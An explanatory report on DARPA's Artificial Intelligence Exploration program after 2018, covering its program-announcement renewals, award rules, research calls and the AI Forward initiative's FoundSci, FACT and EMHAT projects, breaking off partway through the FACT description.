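# DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Exploration program after 2018: renewals, changing topics and the AI Forward initiative

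## What AIE is and how its program announcements were renewed

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. In July 2018 it created Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE) to pay for small, fast studies of untested ideas in AI. A team that wins an AIE award has up to 18 months, and typically up to $1 million, to find out whether an idea is workable enough to justify a larger program.

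DARPA launched AIE on July 20, 2018, with the statement *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts*. In it, deputy director Peter Highnam said the aim was to put researchers on contract quickly so they could test new concepts, some of which might grow into full research programs. The agency modeled AIE on Disruptioneering, a fast-track scheme of its Defense Sciences Office, and opened AIE to all of its offices.

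An AIE program announcement sets general rules for a limited period, covering who may apply, how DARPA judges proposals and how it pays. The announcement provides no funding, and DARPA may disregard a proposal that responds only to it. DARPA offers funding through AIE Opportunities, each of which calls for proposals on one research topic under the program announcement then in force. The winners sign an "other transaction (OT) for prototype", a defense agreement outside the standard federal procurement rules.

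AIE is therefore a way of funding research, with the research topics set out in individual calls. It is also distinct from two larger efforts often mentioned with it. AI Next, the investment campaign that DARPA announced in September 2018, included AIE as a component. AI Forward is the agency's 2023 initiative on trustworthy AI, and its workshops produced ideas for AIE calls.

### The rules of 2018

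DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), numbered DARPA-PA-18-02, set out the original rules. A project started with a call that had to stay open for at least 30 days. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchasing, would have required 45 days, but DARPA noted in a footnote that OTs are not subject to it.

Applicants submitted three volumes on mandatory templates: a technical and management plan, a price, and administrative declarations. DARPA weighed scientific and technical merit most heavily, then relevance to its mission, then price. It judged each proposal against these criteria rather than against other proposals, but a good proposal could still go unfunded because money was limited. Before this evaluation, DARPA could reject proposals that did not offer insight into "third-wave" AI, its name for AI that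 adapts to context, as opposed to rule-based (first-wave) and statistical (second-wave) systems. It could also reject work that was already complete or ideas that any government agency had already agreed to fund.

Every proposal had to cover two phases. Phase 1, a feasibility study, would take roughly three to nine months, and Phase 2, a proof of concept, would take roughly nine to 15. DARPA did not expect the two together to exceed 18 months. It treated Phase 2 as an option, and could buy both phases at the outset or buy Phase 1 and decide on Phase 2 after reviewing the results and its budget. Applicants had to keep their offers valid for 365 days to allow time for that decision.

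The ceiling was $1,000,000 for both phases together, and it counted the team's own contribution as well as the government's. That second part matters for some applicants. Under the law that governs these agreements, DARPA could use an OT only if one of four conditions held:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution took a significant part in the project;
- all the significant participants outside the government were small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
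- sources other than the federal government paid at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive found in writing that exceptional circumstances justified the arrangement.

A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, an organization that has gone at least a year without a defense contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards. Nonprofit universities did not have to share costs. The one-third cost share therefore fell mainly on established defense contractors that applied without a suitable partner. Such a firm could receive at most about $667,000 from DARPA.

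Much of the promised speed was supposed to come from the contract. Negotiating OT clauses can take a long time, so DARPA attached a model agreement to the program announcement. Applicants could propose edits. If they sent none, DARPA assumed they had read the model and agreed to it in principle. Teams would generally keep ownership of the software and data they developed, and the government would take a license on negotiated terms.

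DARPA paid by fixed milestones. The agency and the team agreed beforehand on a list of accomplishments with a sum against each, and the team collected each sum when it delivered. A call from September 2020, DARPA's *Reduction of Entropy for Probabilistic Organization (REPO)*, is a good example of the detail involved. The agency wanted software that could help analysts work out the design of aging equipment from disordered drawings, circuit schematics and source code. It fixed seven milestones:

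- month 1: a written plan of experiments;
- month 3: a rudimentary pass over unsorted data;
- month 6: identification of the main chips on a schematic;
- month 9: matching of schematics with source code;
- month 12: automatic reconstruction of whole design projects, with any missing files flagged;
- month 15: use of the records in version control systems;
- month 18: use of reports, flowcharts and other ordinary documents.

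DARPA allotted up to $600,000 to the first five and up to $400,000 to the last two. It also gave Phase 1 12 months and Phase 2 six, well outside the 2018 ranges. DARPA could evidently adjust the division into phases in each call, while the totals of 18 months and $1,000,000 stayed the same.

DARPA did not plan to buy anything at the end of Phase 2. However, if a team had proved its concept and a deliverable prototype was achievable, the agency could modify the agreement to pay for more development. It could also award a follow-on production contract, provided that the team had completed the entire prototype project and the original agreement had allowed for one. The $1,000,000 limit therefore applied only to the exploration, and a successful team could in principle earn more.

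### The renewals

Calls take most of their rules from a program announcement, which expires on its closing date. In the REPO call, for example, DARPA referred applicants to the program announcement then in force for eligibility, proposal format, evaluation and award terms. To keep issuing calls, DARPA has to renew the program announcement by posting a new one with a new number and closing date. A renewal adds no money by itself and does not extend projects already under way.

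DARPA has renewed AIE at least six times.

| Program announcement | Posted | Closed | Ceiling per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA-PA-18-02 | July 20, 2018 | July 20, 2019 | $1,000,000 |
| DARPA-PA-19-03 | August 2019 | No date found | $1,000,000 |
| DARPA-PA-20-02 | August 20, 2020 | August 19, 2021 | $1,000,000 |
| DARPA-PA-21-04 | August 20, 2021 | No date found | $1,000,000 |
| DARPA-PA-22-02 | August 19, 2022 | No date found | No figure found |
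| DARPA-PA-23-04 | August 21, 2023 | October 29, 2024, after an extension | $1,000,000 |
| DARPA-PA-25-03 | December 5, 2024 | December 4, 2025 | No figure found |

Some rows are better supported than others. The main source for 2019 is DARPA's web page on its earlier campaign, *AI Next Campaign*, which states that AIE was "renewed in August 2019". *AI Next Campaign* also lists the numbers DARPA-PA-19-03, for older calls, and DARPA-PA-22-02, for later ones, but gives no posting dates. Matching them to August 2019 and August 2022 is an inference from the digits, but a safe one, because the other years have their own numbers. An undated Federal Times article, apparently from 2019, reported an AIE posting of August 1 with awards of up to $1 million.

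SAM Daily's *Program Announcement for AIE* (2020), a reprint of the official notice, gives the 2020 dates. The trade publication Intelligence Community News reported the next two renewals in *DARPA announces fast-track AIE program* for 2021 and *DARPA launches artificial intelligence exploration program* for 2022. The ceiling for the 2021 announcement comes from a call DARPA issued under it the following June, which the same publication covered in *DARPA posts EC AIE opportunity*.

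The 2023 ceiling was almost certainly $1,000,000 for the two project phases together. This limit appears in a summary of DARPA's price template on Sweetspot, a contract-search site, and agrees with the earlier announcements. Another line in the same collection of document summaries, *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)*, instead gives the limit as $1,000,000 for each phase.

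DARPA renewed the AIE program announcement every August for five years. In 2019 there was a gap of at least 12 days between announcements, while in 2021 one closed on August 19 and the next appeared on August 20. In August 2024, DARPA kept the existing announcement, DARPA-PA-23-04, open instead of posting a new one. SAM Daily's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), a notice of September 13, has a deadline of October 29, 2024. DARPA-PA-23-04 thus ran for more than 14 months. Thirty-seven days after it closed, DARPA posted DARPA-PA-25-03.

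The extension also explains why no AIE program announcement with a number beginning with "24" appears in the record, since none was needed if the 2023 rules covered the period. The first two digits seem to follow the federal fiscal year, which starts on October 1, so a December 2024 announcement belongs to fiscal 2025.

### What stayed and what changed

AIE's basic terms changed little between 2018 and 2023. DARPA kept using OTs for prototypes, with fixed milestones and a feasibility study followed by an optional proof of concept. It also kept the same award ceiling without adjusting it for inflation, so a maximum award paid for less research in 2023 than in 2018. It is unclear whether the latest program announcement, DARPA-PA-25-03, kept that ceiling, because no figure for it was found.

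In 2018, AIE calls had to stay open for at least 30 days, but by the 2021 renewal, Intelligence Community News reported, they would stay open for at most 30 days. The change may have come earlier in practice, since DARPA posted the REPO call on September 8, 2020, and wanted proposals by October 7, 29 days later. Enabling Confidence, a call on statistical models for the outputs of machine learning systems, ran from June 1 to June 30, 2022.

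Four weeks is a short time to assemble a team, a technical plan and a price. For some calls, DARPA also published advance notices. Intelligence Community News lists one for Enabling Confidence on May 5, 2022, eight weeks before proposals were due, which gave applicants who saw it twice as long to prepare. The short window probably favors organizations that already follow DARPA's postings, despite the agency's stated hope of making it easier for new people to contribute.

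DARPA also changed how it described the program's purpose. It still mentioned third-wave AI in the 2023 renewal, but the phrase does not appear in the published summary of DARPA-PA-25-03.

### Ninety days from when?

The best-known promise of AIE is that DARPA will act within 90 days. When those 90 days start differs between documents, and sometimes within one.

In the introduction to the 2018 program announcement, DARPA said it would go from "idea inception" to exploratory research in fewer than 90 days. In the passage about the model agreement, it counted instead from the inception of the AIE Opportunity, meaning the call. In its launch statement the same day, DARPA said projects would start within three months of an opportunity announcement. The 2021 and 2022 renewals again used idea inception as the starting point.

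According to the text of DARPA-PA-25-03 reproduced by the contracting news site OrangeSlices AI, DARPA intends to make awards within 90 calendar days of posting a call on SAM.gov, the federal contracting website. Each call must also state a deadline for signature. If DARPA and the winner have not both signed by then, DARPA may stop negotiating.

In the REPO call of September 2020, DARPA measured its 90-day target from two different starting points. It described the goal of AIE as a new investment in less than 90 days from idea inception. A few paragraphs later, it reserved the right to drop negotiations that had not ended in signatures by December 4, 2020, to protect the goal of an award within 90 days of posting. DARPA therefore did not start with the more ambitious target and only later switch to the easier one. The call also shows that the walk-away clause in DARPA-PA-25-03 was at least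 four years old when that announcement came out.

Counting from the idea includes the time a program manager needs to develop a topic, clear it internally and write the call. Outsiders cannot verify that count because nobody publishes the date of the idea. Counting from the posting excludes that time, and anyone with the notice and the award date can verify it.

The REPO schedule illustrates how tight even the easier version is. The last day for signature was 87 days after posting. Applicants had the first 29 days, which left DARPA 58 to read the proposals, choose among them and settle terms.

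Taken literally, a 90-day limit counted from "idea inception" looks close to impossible for some calls. According to dates in Intelligence Community News, DARPA published an advance notice of a call on In-Pixel Intelligent Processing on March 24, 2021 and the call itself 42 days later, on May 5. If applicants had the usual month or so to respond, about 18 of the 90 days would have remained for evaluation, negotiation and signature, even if the idea arose on the day of the advance notice. The 90-day commitment is best read as starting on the posting date, with "idea inception" as a slogan.

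These documents do not show how often DARPA met the commitment. The walk-away clause would also complicate any count. If DARPA abandoned slow negotiations on day 90, it could still report that all its awards came on time, because the teams it dropped would not be counted.

### Is AIE still running?

DARPA-PA-25-03 closed on December 4, 2025, according to SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), another contract-search listing. DARPA does not seem to have extended it, although it did extend the previous announcement. Granted's *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE) Program Announcement* includes a copy of the SAM.gov record with a site notice from late July 2026 at the top. The record's history shows only the original version, inactive from January 3, 2026.

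A web search found no successor. This is weak evidence that none exists, because DARPA could have issued a notice that none of the commercial sites copied. Still, every earlier renewal left some record, and the earlier gaps with known dates lasted weeks. If there is no successor, the current gap had reached a year by December 2026.

DARPA's AI Forward page, *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, however, still described AIE in the present tense in May 2026, as a series of funding opportunities with projects that start within three months of an announcement. This is weak evidence that AIE was still active, because the most recent dated items on the page are from March 2024 and the sentences about AIE closely follow the 2018 launch statement. DARPA may not have reviewed them since the last program announcement closed.

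DARPA's AI Next page, which has a passage on AIE, ends with the notice "This program is now complete". The notice refers to AI Next, not AIE. AIE continued after AI Next ended, and DARPA posted at least one more AIE program announcement after the last one the page mentions.

Most likely, AIE has had no open program announcement since December 4, 2025, and DARPA cannot issue new AIE calls until it posts one. No statement from DARPA that it has ended the program has been found. DARPA could revive AIE with a single notice, as it did after the shorter gap in 2024.

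Projects that already have funding can continue after the program announcement closes, because each has its own signed agreement and schedule. For example, if DARPA had posted a last call in early November 2025, with proposals due just before the announcement closed, agreements could have been signed up to 90 days after posting. With 18 months of work, a team on that call would still be delivering milestones in the summer of 2027.

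## How AIE's research topics changed

DARPA presented AIE in 2018 as a search for "third-wave" AI. By December 2024, the published summary of the program announcement no longer used the phrase, and some of the latest AIE projects were associated with AI Forward, the initiative on trustworthy AI. The wording of the program announcements and the topics of the individual calls support slightly different conclusions about whether AIE moved from one theme to the other.

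### What DARPA meant by third-wave AI

On its AI Next page, DARPA divides the history of AI into three waves. First-wave systems follow rules that experts write by hand, as tax preparation software does. They can work well, but writing the rules is slow and expensive. Second-wave systems, such as neural networks, learn statistical patterns from large collections of examples, which are expensive to collect, label and check. Third-wave systems would "understand and reason in context".

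Suppose a system has to find boats in aerial photographs. A first-wave program would need rules describing hulls, and a second-wave program would need thousands of labeled pictures. A third-wave program would also take the setting into account, since an object in a wheat field is probably not a boat.

In its 2018 program announcement, DARPA defined third-wave AI more loosely, as theory and applications that address the limitations of the first two waves. Almost any new idea in AI could fit that definition. Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, instead described a third wave focused on partnering human users with machine learning systems, according to Defense Daily's *DARPA Releasing New Project Opportunities For 'Third Wave' AI Research*.

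### When the phrase disappeared

In the summary of the 2018 announcement, DARPA proposed to explore "what the AI 'third wave' science and technologies of the future could be". The summary of DARPA-PA-25-03, as reproduced by OrangeSlices AI, has the same sentence without "third wave".

DARPA still used the phrase "third wave" in its 2021 renewal, which Intelligence Community News quoted. When DARPA renewed the program in August 2023, ExecutiveGov reported that it wanted "third wave" applications. The phrase remained after DARPA extended the 2023 rules, since Sweetspot's summary of the amended announcement mentions both third-wave AI and the extended deadline. DARPA therefore most likely dropped the phrase when it wrote DARPA-PA-25-03. The summary of that announcement omits it, but the full text may still contain it.

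DARPA does not appear to have explained the change. It may simply have been updating its terminology, since "third wave" was a term used in AI Next, which DARPA has marked as complete.

The press was still using DARPA's "third wave" label in 2024. *DARPA Issues RFI for Human-Machine Teaming Research Opportunity* (Bennet, 2024) linked a call with a February 2 deadline to DARPA's "third wave" of AI investments. Defense One's *DARPA's '3rd Wave' AI Aims to Compute Uncertainty Along with Accuracy* (2022) applied the label to Enabling Confidence, the call on statistical models for machine learning outputs. Both articles also describe AIE as new, though it was almost four years old when the 2022 article appeared and over five when the 2024 article did. The reporters were evidently working from DARPA's standard introduction to AIE, so their use of the label is weak evidence about either topic.

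DARPA has used the language of trust since AIE began. In July 2018 it described a future in which machines may serve as "trusted and collaborative partners" on national security problems. DARPA (2020) repeated the sentence word for word. The agency was still using it in September 2024 and kept it in the notice for DARPA-PA-25-03.

### The calls

The table sorts the 18 identifiable AIE calls by field. If a call's own number is missing, the table lists the program announcement in force at the time.

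| Field | Call | Number | Posted | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE) | PA-18-02-01 | August 17, 2018 | Discover, curate and apply knowledge automatically |
| Science and engineering | Artificial Intelligence Research Associate (AIRA) | PA-18-02-02 | September 28, 2018 | Give scientists an AI associate |
| Science and engineering | Reduction of Entropy for Probabilistic Organization (REPO) | PA-20-02-02 | September 8, 2020 | Reconstruct old designs from disordered files |
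| Science and engineering | Critical Mineral Assessments with AI Support (CriticalMAAS) | PA-22-02 | No date found; due June 6, 2023 | Automate parts of mineral assessments |
| Science and engineering | Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci) | Probably PA-23-04 | No date found | Apply large general-purpose models to science |
| Hardware and efficiency | Microscale Bio-mimetic Robust Artificial Intelligence Networks (µBRAIN) | PA-18-02-03 | Between September 2018 and January 2019 | Compute with the economy of small insects |
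| Hardware and efficiency | Tensors for Reprogrammable Intelligent Array Demonstrations (TRIAD) | PA-20-02 | April 1, 2021 | Use tensor processing in reprogrammable arrays |
| Hardware and efficiency | In-Pixel Intelligent Processing (IP2) | PA-20-02 | May 5, 2021 | Process images inside a sensor's pixels |
| Military decision-making | CREATE | PA-19-03 | September 3, 2019 | Coordinate scattered machines without central control |
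| Military decision-making | Gamebreaker | PA-19-03-05 | No date found | Find what unbalances a game or simulation |
| Security | Artificial Intelligence Mitigations of Emergent Execution (AIMEE) | PA-19-03-02 | No date found | Counter unintended computation with varied classifiers |
| Human-AI interaction | Intelligent Neural Interfaces (INI) | PA-18-02-04 | January 31, 2019 | Improve links between nervous systems and machines |
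| Human-AI interaction | Teaching AI to Leverage Overlooked Residuals (TAILOR) | PA-18-02 | April 29, 2019 | Fit performance interventions to individuals |
| Human-AI interaction | EMHAT | PA-23-04 | January 2024 | Model and evaluate human-AI teams |
| Human-AI interaction | FACT | Probably PA-23-04 | No date found | Accountability in conversation |
| Reliability | Enabling Confidence | PA-21-04 | June 1, 2022 | Compute uncertainty along with answers |
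| Unclear | PEARLS | PA-21-04 | November 3, 2021 | None found |
| Unclear | MIPs | PA-21-04 | May 2022 | None found |

Most of the dates for 2021 and 2022 come from a running list of AIE stories at Intelligence Community News. The rows for FoundSci and FACT have the weakest sourcing. Granted AI, a grant-search site, lists both as AI Forward programs and describes AIE calls as the funding mechanism, but no call number or date has been found for either.

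The responsible office is clear for only four calls. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Research Associate (AIRA)* (2018) came from the Defense Sciences Office, and REPO and CriticalMAAS came from the Information Innovation Office. DARPA's *Future Artificial Intelligence Exploration Opportunity* (2021), the advance notice for TRIAD, names the Strategic Technology Office. MeriTalk reported another AIE notice from the Microsystems Technology Office. At least four offices used AIE, which helps explain why the topics vary so much.

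The table is missing some calls. Gamebreaker was numbered as the fifth call under DARPA-PA-19-03, but the table includes only three from that period. REPO was the second under DARPA-PA-20-02, and the first has not been found. With these missing calls, the total is probably at least 21. Time-Aware Machine Intelligence, Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning and AI-assisted Climate Tipping-point Modeling may also have been AIE calls, but their numbers and dates are unconfirmed.

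A search also found no calls under DARPA-PA-25-03, which was open for a year. If DARPA issued none, it funded nothing under that announcement. The last call with a known date, from January 2024, was on human-AI teams.

Walker said DARPA would continue releasing topics monthly. The pace appears to have been slower even at the start, since the fourth call came out on January 31, 2019, more than six months after AIE began.

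Some similar DARPA projects do not belong in the table. Serial Interactions in Imperfect Information Games Applied to Complex Military Decision Making (SI3-CMD) is easy to mistake for an AIE project because it offered the same totals as AIE, with $500,000 for an eight-month feasibility study and another $500,000 for a ten-month proof of concept. DARPA's summary describes work on game theory for military decisions involving several players, deception and incomplete information, but does not mention the funding scheme. Bournemouth University's *Serial Interactions in Imperfect Information Games Applied to Complex Military Decision Making* (2018) identifies the project as a Disruption Opportunity, a call under the Disruptioneering scheme. Physics of AI, covered in Route Fifty's *DARPA wants AI with baked-in physics knowledge* (2018), and CLARA, covered in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA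 seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, were also Disruption Opportunities.

### What DARPA wanted from them

The first two calls were about science. DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* (2018) sought proposals on automated knowledge discovery, curation and application, which were due a month after posting, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AIE opportunity*. DARPA then turned to insect-inspired computing and neural interfaces. Its *Microscale Bio-mimetic Robust Artificial Intelligence Networks (µBRAIN)* asked for computing methods based on very small flying insects, which evolution has forced to save size and energy without losing performance. The Intelligent Neural Interfaces (INI) call followed a series of demonstrations in which neural signals had moved paralyzed muscles and controlled prosthetic limbs, robots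 and flight simulators, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts Intelligent Neural Interfaces funding opp*.

TAILOR is the clearest example of third-wave language shaping a topic. DARPA wanted an alternative to one-size-fits-all advice on improving human performance, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA wants AI to improve human performance* (2019). DARPA's *TAILOR* page lists diet, physical training and brain stimulation as example interventions. Researchers usually judge these by their average effect on a group, and treat each person's departure from the average, the residual, as noise. If a training plan makes soldiers 30 seconds faster on average over a set distance but makes one soldier 10 seconds slower, that soldier's residual is 40 seconds. DARPA thought AI could learn from such residuals which intervention suits which person. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA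 posts TAILOR program solicitation*, the agency wanted "third wave" methods that reason about context and make counterfactual predictions, which estimate what would have happened to the same person under a different intervention.

The calls found from the following year are more military. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches CREATE program* (2019) describes CREATE as research on groups of drones, satellites, ground sensors or robots that must work together with limited central coordination, a problem that earlier research on individual machines had not addressed. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Mitigations of Emergent Execution (AIMEE)* gives its technical subject as diversity among machine learning classifiers. Emergent execution is computation that a system's designers never intended and that an attacker may be able to exploit.

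Game designers try to keep a game balanced, so that no tactic or piece wins too easily. DARPA's *Gamebreaker* aimed to automate the study of balance in order to find the capabilities, tactics or rule changes that would most destabilize a game or simulation. DARPA was presumably interested because whatever destabilizes a realistic war game might also give one side an advantage in a war.

REPO, from September 2020, was much more practical. DARPA reasoned that aircraft, satellites and jet turbines stay in service for decades, and the reasons behind their design may be hard to recover by the time engineers come to update them. REPO's software would match the chips on a circuit board with their source code, then infer how signals move through the board. In one of DARPA's examples, the software connects a programmable chip on a schematic with its code, its constraint file and the board's test specification,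 and identifies the whole board as an Ethernet device.

DARPA did not use the phrase "third wave" in its technical description of REPO, and it allowed "a variety of AI methods". AIE's general rules included a third-wave test, but a useful tool for sorting old engineering files could evidently still qualify as AIE research. This suggests that the label did not constrain DARPA much when it chose topics.

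In Enabling Confidence, from June 2022, DARPA sought machine learning systems that compute their uncertainty along with each answer. Statistical methods combine sources of information by giving more weight to the more certain ones, but a machine learning system may not provide a usable measure of its own uncertainty. Suppose a radar puts a vehicle 100 meters away with a typical error of 10 meters, and a neural network working from a camera puts it at 130 meters. The standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, so the combined estimate is 124 meters if the network's typical error is 5 meters and 103 meters if it is 30 meters. Without knowing the network's error, nobody can tell which combined estimate to use.

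A year later, the subject was geology. According to CMISA's *DARPA Opportunities*, a list of calls, DARPA wanted CriticalMAAS to use AI and automation to support assessments of critical minerals, which are those that an economy or a military needs and might have trouble obtaining. Like REPO, CriticalMAAS seems to apply AI to a slow analytical job more than it searches for a new kind of AI.

### Did AIE turn toward trustworthy AI?

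The calls found so far break down as follows.

| Program announcement | Science and engineering | Hardware | Military | Security | Human-AI | Reliability | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-18-02 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| PA-19-03 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| PA-20-02 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| PA-21-04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PA-22-02 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
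| PA-23-04 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| PA-25-03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calls in the bottom half of the table are the best evidence for a turn toward trust. Enabling Confidence was about knowing when to rely on a machine, and two of the three calls under DARPA-PA-23-04 were about how people and AI systems work or talk together. The human-AI column also has two calls in the first period, INI and TAILOR, but they fit there only loosely. INI was about connecting machines to nerves, and TAILOR was about choosing diets and training plans. Without them, the table has no human-AI call before 2024.

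These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. Finding two more hardware calls from 2023 or 2024 would reduce the human-AI share for that period from two in three to two in five. DARPA was already concerned with trust in September 2018, when it said in the AIRA call that it wanted AI to become an insightful and trusted associate for scientists. Science and engineering is the most consistent field, running from the first call in 2018 to FoundSci.

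Trust-related topics may well have increased modestly from 2022, but the evidence does not support the further claim that trustworthiness replaced third-wave AI. DARPA issued both Enabling Confidence and the 2024 call on human-AI teams while its program announcements still used the "third wave" label, and the call on human-AI teams fits Walker's description of the third wave as a partnership between people and machines. Any change in topics also came before DARPA dropped the phrase. No call under DARPA-PA-25-03 has turned up, so we can't tell whether dropping it affected what DARPA funded.

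## What AI Forward is and which AIE projects came from it

AI Forward is DARPA's initiative to find new research directions for AI that people can trust in national security work. DARPA collected ideas at two workshops in the summer of 2023, then funded research on some of them through AIE, a separate program. Three AIE projects resulted, one on AI for science, one on conversations with AI systems and one on human-AI teams.

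### How AI Forward differs from AI Next

DARPA says on its AI Forward page that it has invested more than $2 billion since 2018 through AI Next, which was a spending campaign. AI Forward has a narrower theme, trustworthiness, and DARPA describes it as building on the success of AI Next.

DARPA introduced AI Forward in October 2022, ExecutiveGov reported the following February. According to DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*, the agency thought of the initiative before ChatGPT came out that November. Matt Turek, deputy director of the Information Innovation Office (I2O), which led AI Forward, told DefenseScoop that systems like ChatGPT were impressive but not reliable enough for life-or-death decisions. He was particularly interested in research that commercial investment might not drive.

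It is unclear how much DARPA has spent on AI Forward. Griffin (2026), in *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*, a post on a grant-search company's blog, says the initiative received $310 million in the budget request for fiscal 2025. Griffin probably misattributed the figure. In slides that Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, presented in April 2024 (included in the Emerging Technologies Institute's *FY25 DoD S&T Budget Priorities*, 2024), $310 million is the request for "Artificial Intelligence", one of five example investment areas. AI Forward appears on a different slide, as an example portfolio with no amount beside it.

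The three AIE projects could hardly account for $310 million in a year. Ten awards of $1 million under each call would have totaled $30 million over about 18 months. AI Forward may have involved other spending, but no DARPA budget figure for the initiative itself has turned up.

### What DARPA means by trustworthy

DARPA describes trustworthy AI as technology that operates reliably, interacts appropriately with people, and meets pressing national security and societal needs ethically. It does not set a pass-or-fail test for these aims. Turek put the goal more bluntly at a think tank event in March 2024, where he wanted "AI that we can bet our lives on", without the bet being foolish, according to CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). The qualification matters because people can easily trust a system that does not deserve it.

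When it invited applications for the workshops, DARPA (2023) named three areas of research that it considered essential:

- **Foundational theory** would establish what AI can do in principle and where a particular system's limits lie, which would help designers choose guardrails.
- **AI engineering** would make it possible to build systems that predictably work in the real world as well as in the lab.
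- **Human-AI teaming** would produce systems that can act as fluent and intuitive teammates for people with varied backgrounds.

DARPA also wanted to make advanced models cheaper to train and harder to attack.

Turek explained the engineering problem to DefenseScoop by comparing AI development to bridge building. Engineers know how far a bridge must span and what load it must carry. They can divide the problem into parts, use standards to choose beams that will hold, and know that the parts will work together. AI developers, he said, work more like people who build a bridge, drive trucks over it and rebuild it differently if it falls down. They lack a theory for predicting how a combined system will perform from the capabilities of its parts.

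In the same interview, Turek said that third-wave AI was becoming more important, although he had not yet seen a successful example. He argued that a system that does not understand the context of its goal can go wrong because it does not know which ways of achieving the goal would have side effects. He therefore saw understanding context, the aim of third-wave AI, as part of making AI trustworthy.

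### From 800 ideas to three projects

Workshop applications were due by March 20, 2023. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), I2O director Kathleen Fisher said that a panel of government AI experts assessed applicants' ability to generate new ideas, aiming to assemble a diverse group. The first workshop was online from June 13 to 16, and the second was in Boston from July 31 to August 2. About 100 people attended each. KnowInnovation, which facilitated the workshops, had advised that it could not work productively with more. DARPA turned away people who only wanted to watch because it feared they would make the participants less engaged.

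Participants answered prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if", stuck their answers on a wall and grouped the similar ones. Small groups then picked ideas and discussed what might make them possible or impossible, while assigned reviewers looked for weaknesses and improvements. By Fisher's rough count, this process reduced 800 overlapping ideas to 35. At the end of each workshop, participants produced three-page white papers and ten-minute videos.

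An idea advanced if enough people wanted to keep working on it. This is a sensible way to find topics researchers would want to pursue, but their enthusiasm is weak evidence that an idea is sound or that the military needs it, so DARPA still had to judge both when it chose what to fund.

Fisher named three especially popular technical themes. One was human-AI alignment, which concerns whether AI systems act on what people intend. Another was how to characterize social norms, values and human qualities such as creativity. The third was how to detect and defend against the "weaponization of values". Fisher did not define this term, but it presumably means exploiting people's values to manipulate them. Participants were also interested in AI-enabled attacks. Their more specific suggestions included systems that can reason about their own weaknesses, and federations of AI systems to replace a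 single large one.

In October 2023, Fisher expected DARPA to launch three AIEs, one more than planned. We can now identify the three with confidence because DARPA states on each project's page that the AI Forward workshops informed the project. Granted AI's *AI Forward Initiative*, which copies an official DARPA page, lists the same three.

| Project | Call number | Posted | Related workshop idea |
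|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci) | DARPA-PA-23-04-01 | November 1, 2023 | Creativity; faster science |
| Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) | Probably DARPA-PA-23-04-02 | Probably late 2023 | Friction in human-machine teaming |
| Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) | Probably DARPA-PA-23-04-03 | January 2024 | Better evaluation of AI systems |

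The last column is an inference, except for FACT, since Fisher gave friction as an example of a workshop idea. "Informed" is also a loose word, because DARPA does not say which white papers influenced each call, and its program managers may already have been considering similar topics.

None of the three projects appears to focus on the weaponization of values or AI-enabled attacks, despite the interest in both. Nor does any of them tackle Turek's bridge problem directly. The workshops may have had other effects. Fisher said that DARPA's program managers could use the material when developing new programs, and DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide*, a general call for proposals, describes I2O's plan to use AI Forward to explore research directions. But outsiders would struggle to trace a later program back to a white paper.

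### FoundSci: an AI scientist

FoundSci was the first call under the 2023 program announcement. Granted AI's *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci) Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* reproduces the official notice, which gives a response window of November 1 to 30, 2023. DARPA posted the call 91 days after the Boston workshop ended, so if the idea came from the workshops, the 90 days from "idea inception" had passed before anyone could apply.

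DARPA's *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery* explains that AI systems struggle to produce new hypotheses partly because people have to build in each scientific field's background assumptions, called inductive biases. For example, a system that proposes new proteins needs information about the electrochemical properties a valid protein can have. Supplying this information by hand takes time and restricts the system to possibilities its designers anticipated.

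DARPA wanted an "autonomous scientist" that could find the relevant assumptions itself, propose hypotheses and experiments, and refine them. The system would also estimate its uncertainty and use it to decide what to learn next. Program manager Alvaro Velasquez said the aim was to repeat the success of automatic code generation, according to Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered 'autonomous scientist' to help researchers* (2023).

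FoundSci's connection to trustworthiness is fairly weak. DARPA wanted human scientists to be able to trust how the system acquired knowledge, but most of its description of the program is about creativity and speed. FoundSci also resembles AIRA, the 2018 call for an AI research associate, so DARPA might well have funded something like it without AI Forward. DARPA has marked FoundSci as complete, but the program's page reports no results.

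### FACT: slowing a conversation down

Companies have an incentive to make AI systems easy to use, but DARPA's *FACT* argues that this "frictionless" experience may lead people to accept answers uncritically. Friction here means anything that slows a conversation enough for people to examine their assumptions. DARPA's examples include a system asking, "Have you explored other options?" or stating its own assumptions and checking whether they are valid.

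FACT's algorithms track what each side of the conversation seems to assume and intend, assess the consequences of possible actions, and show the user hidden drawbacks or assumptions, suggesting a change of course where appropriate.

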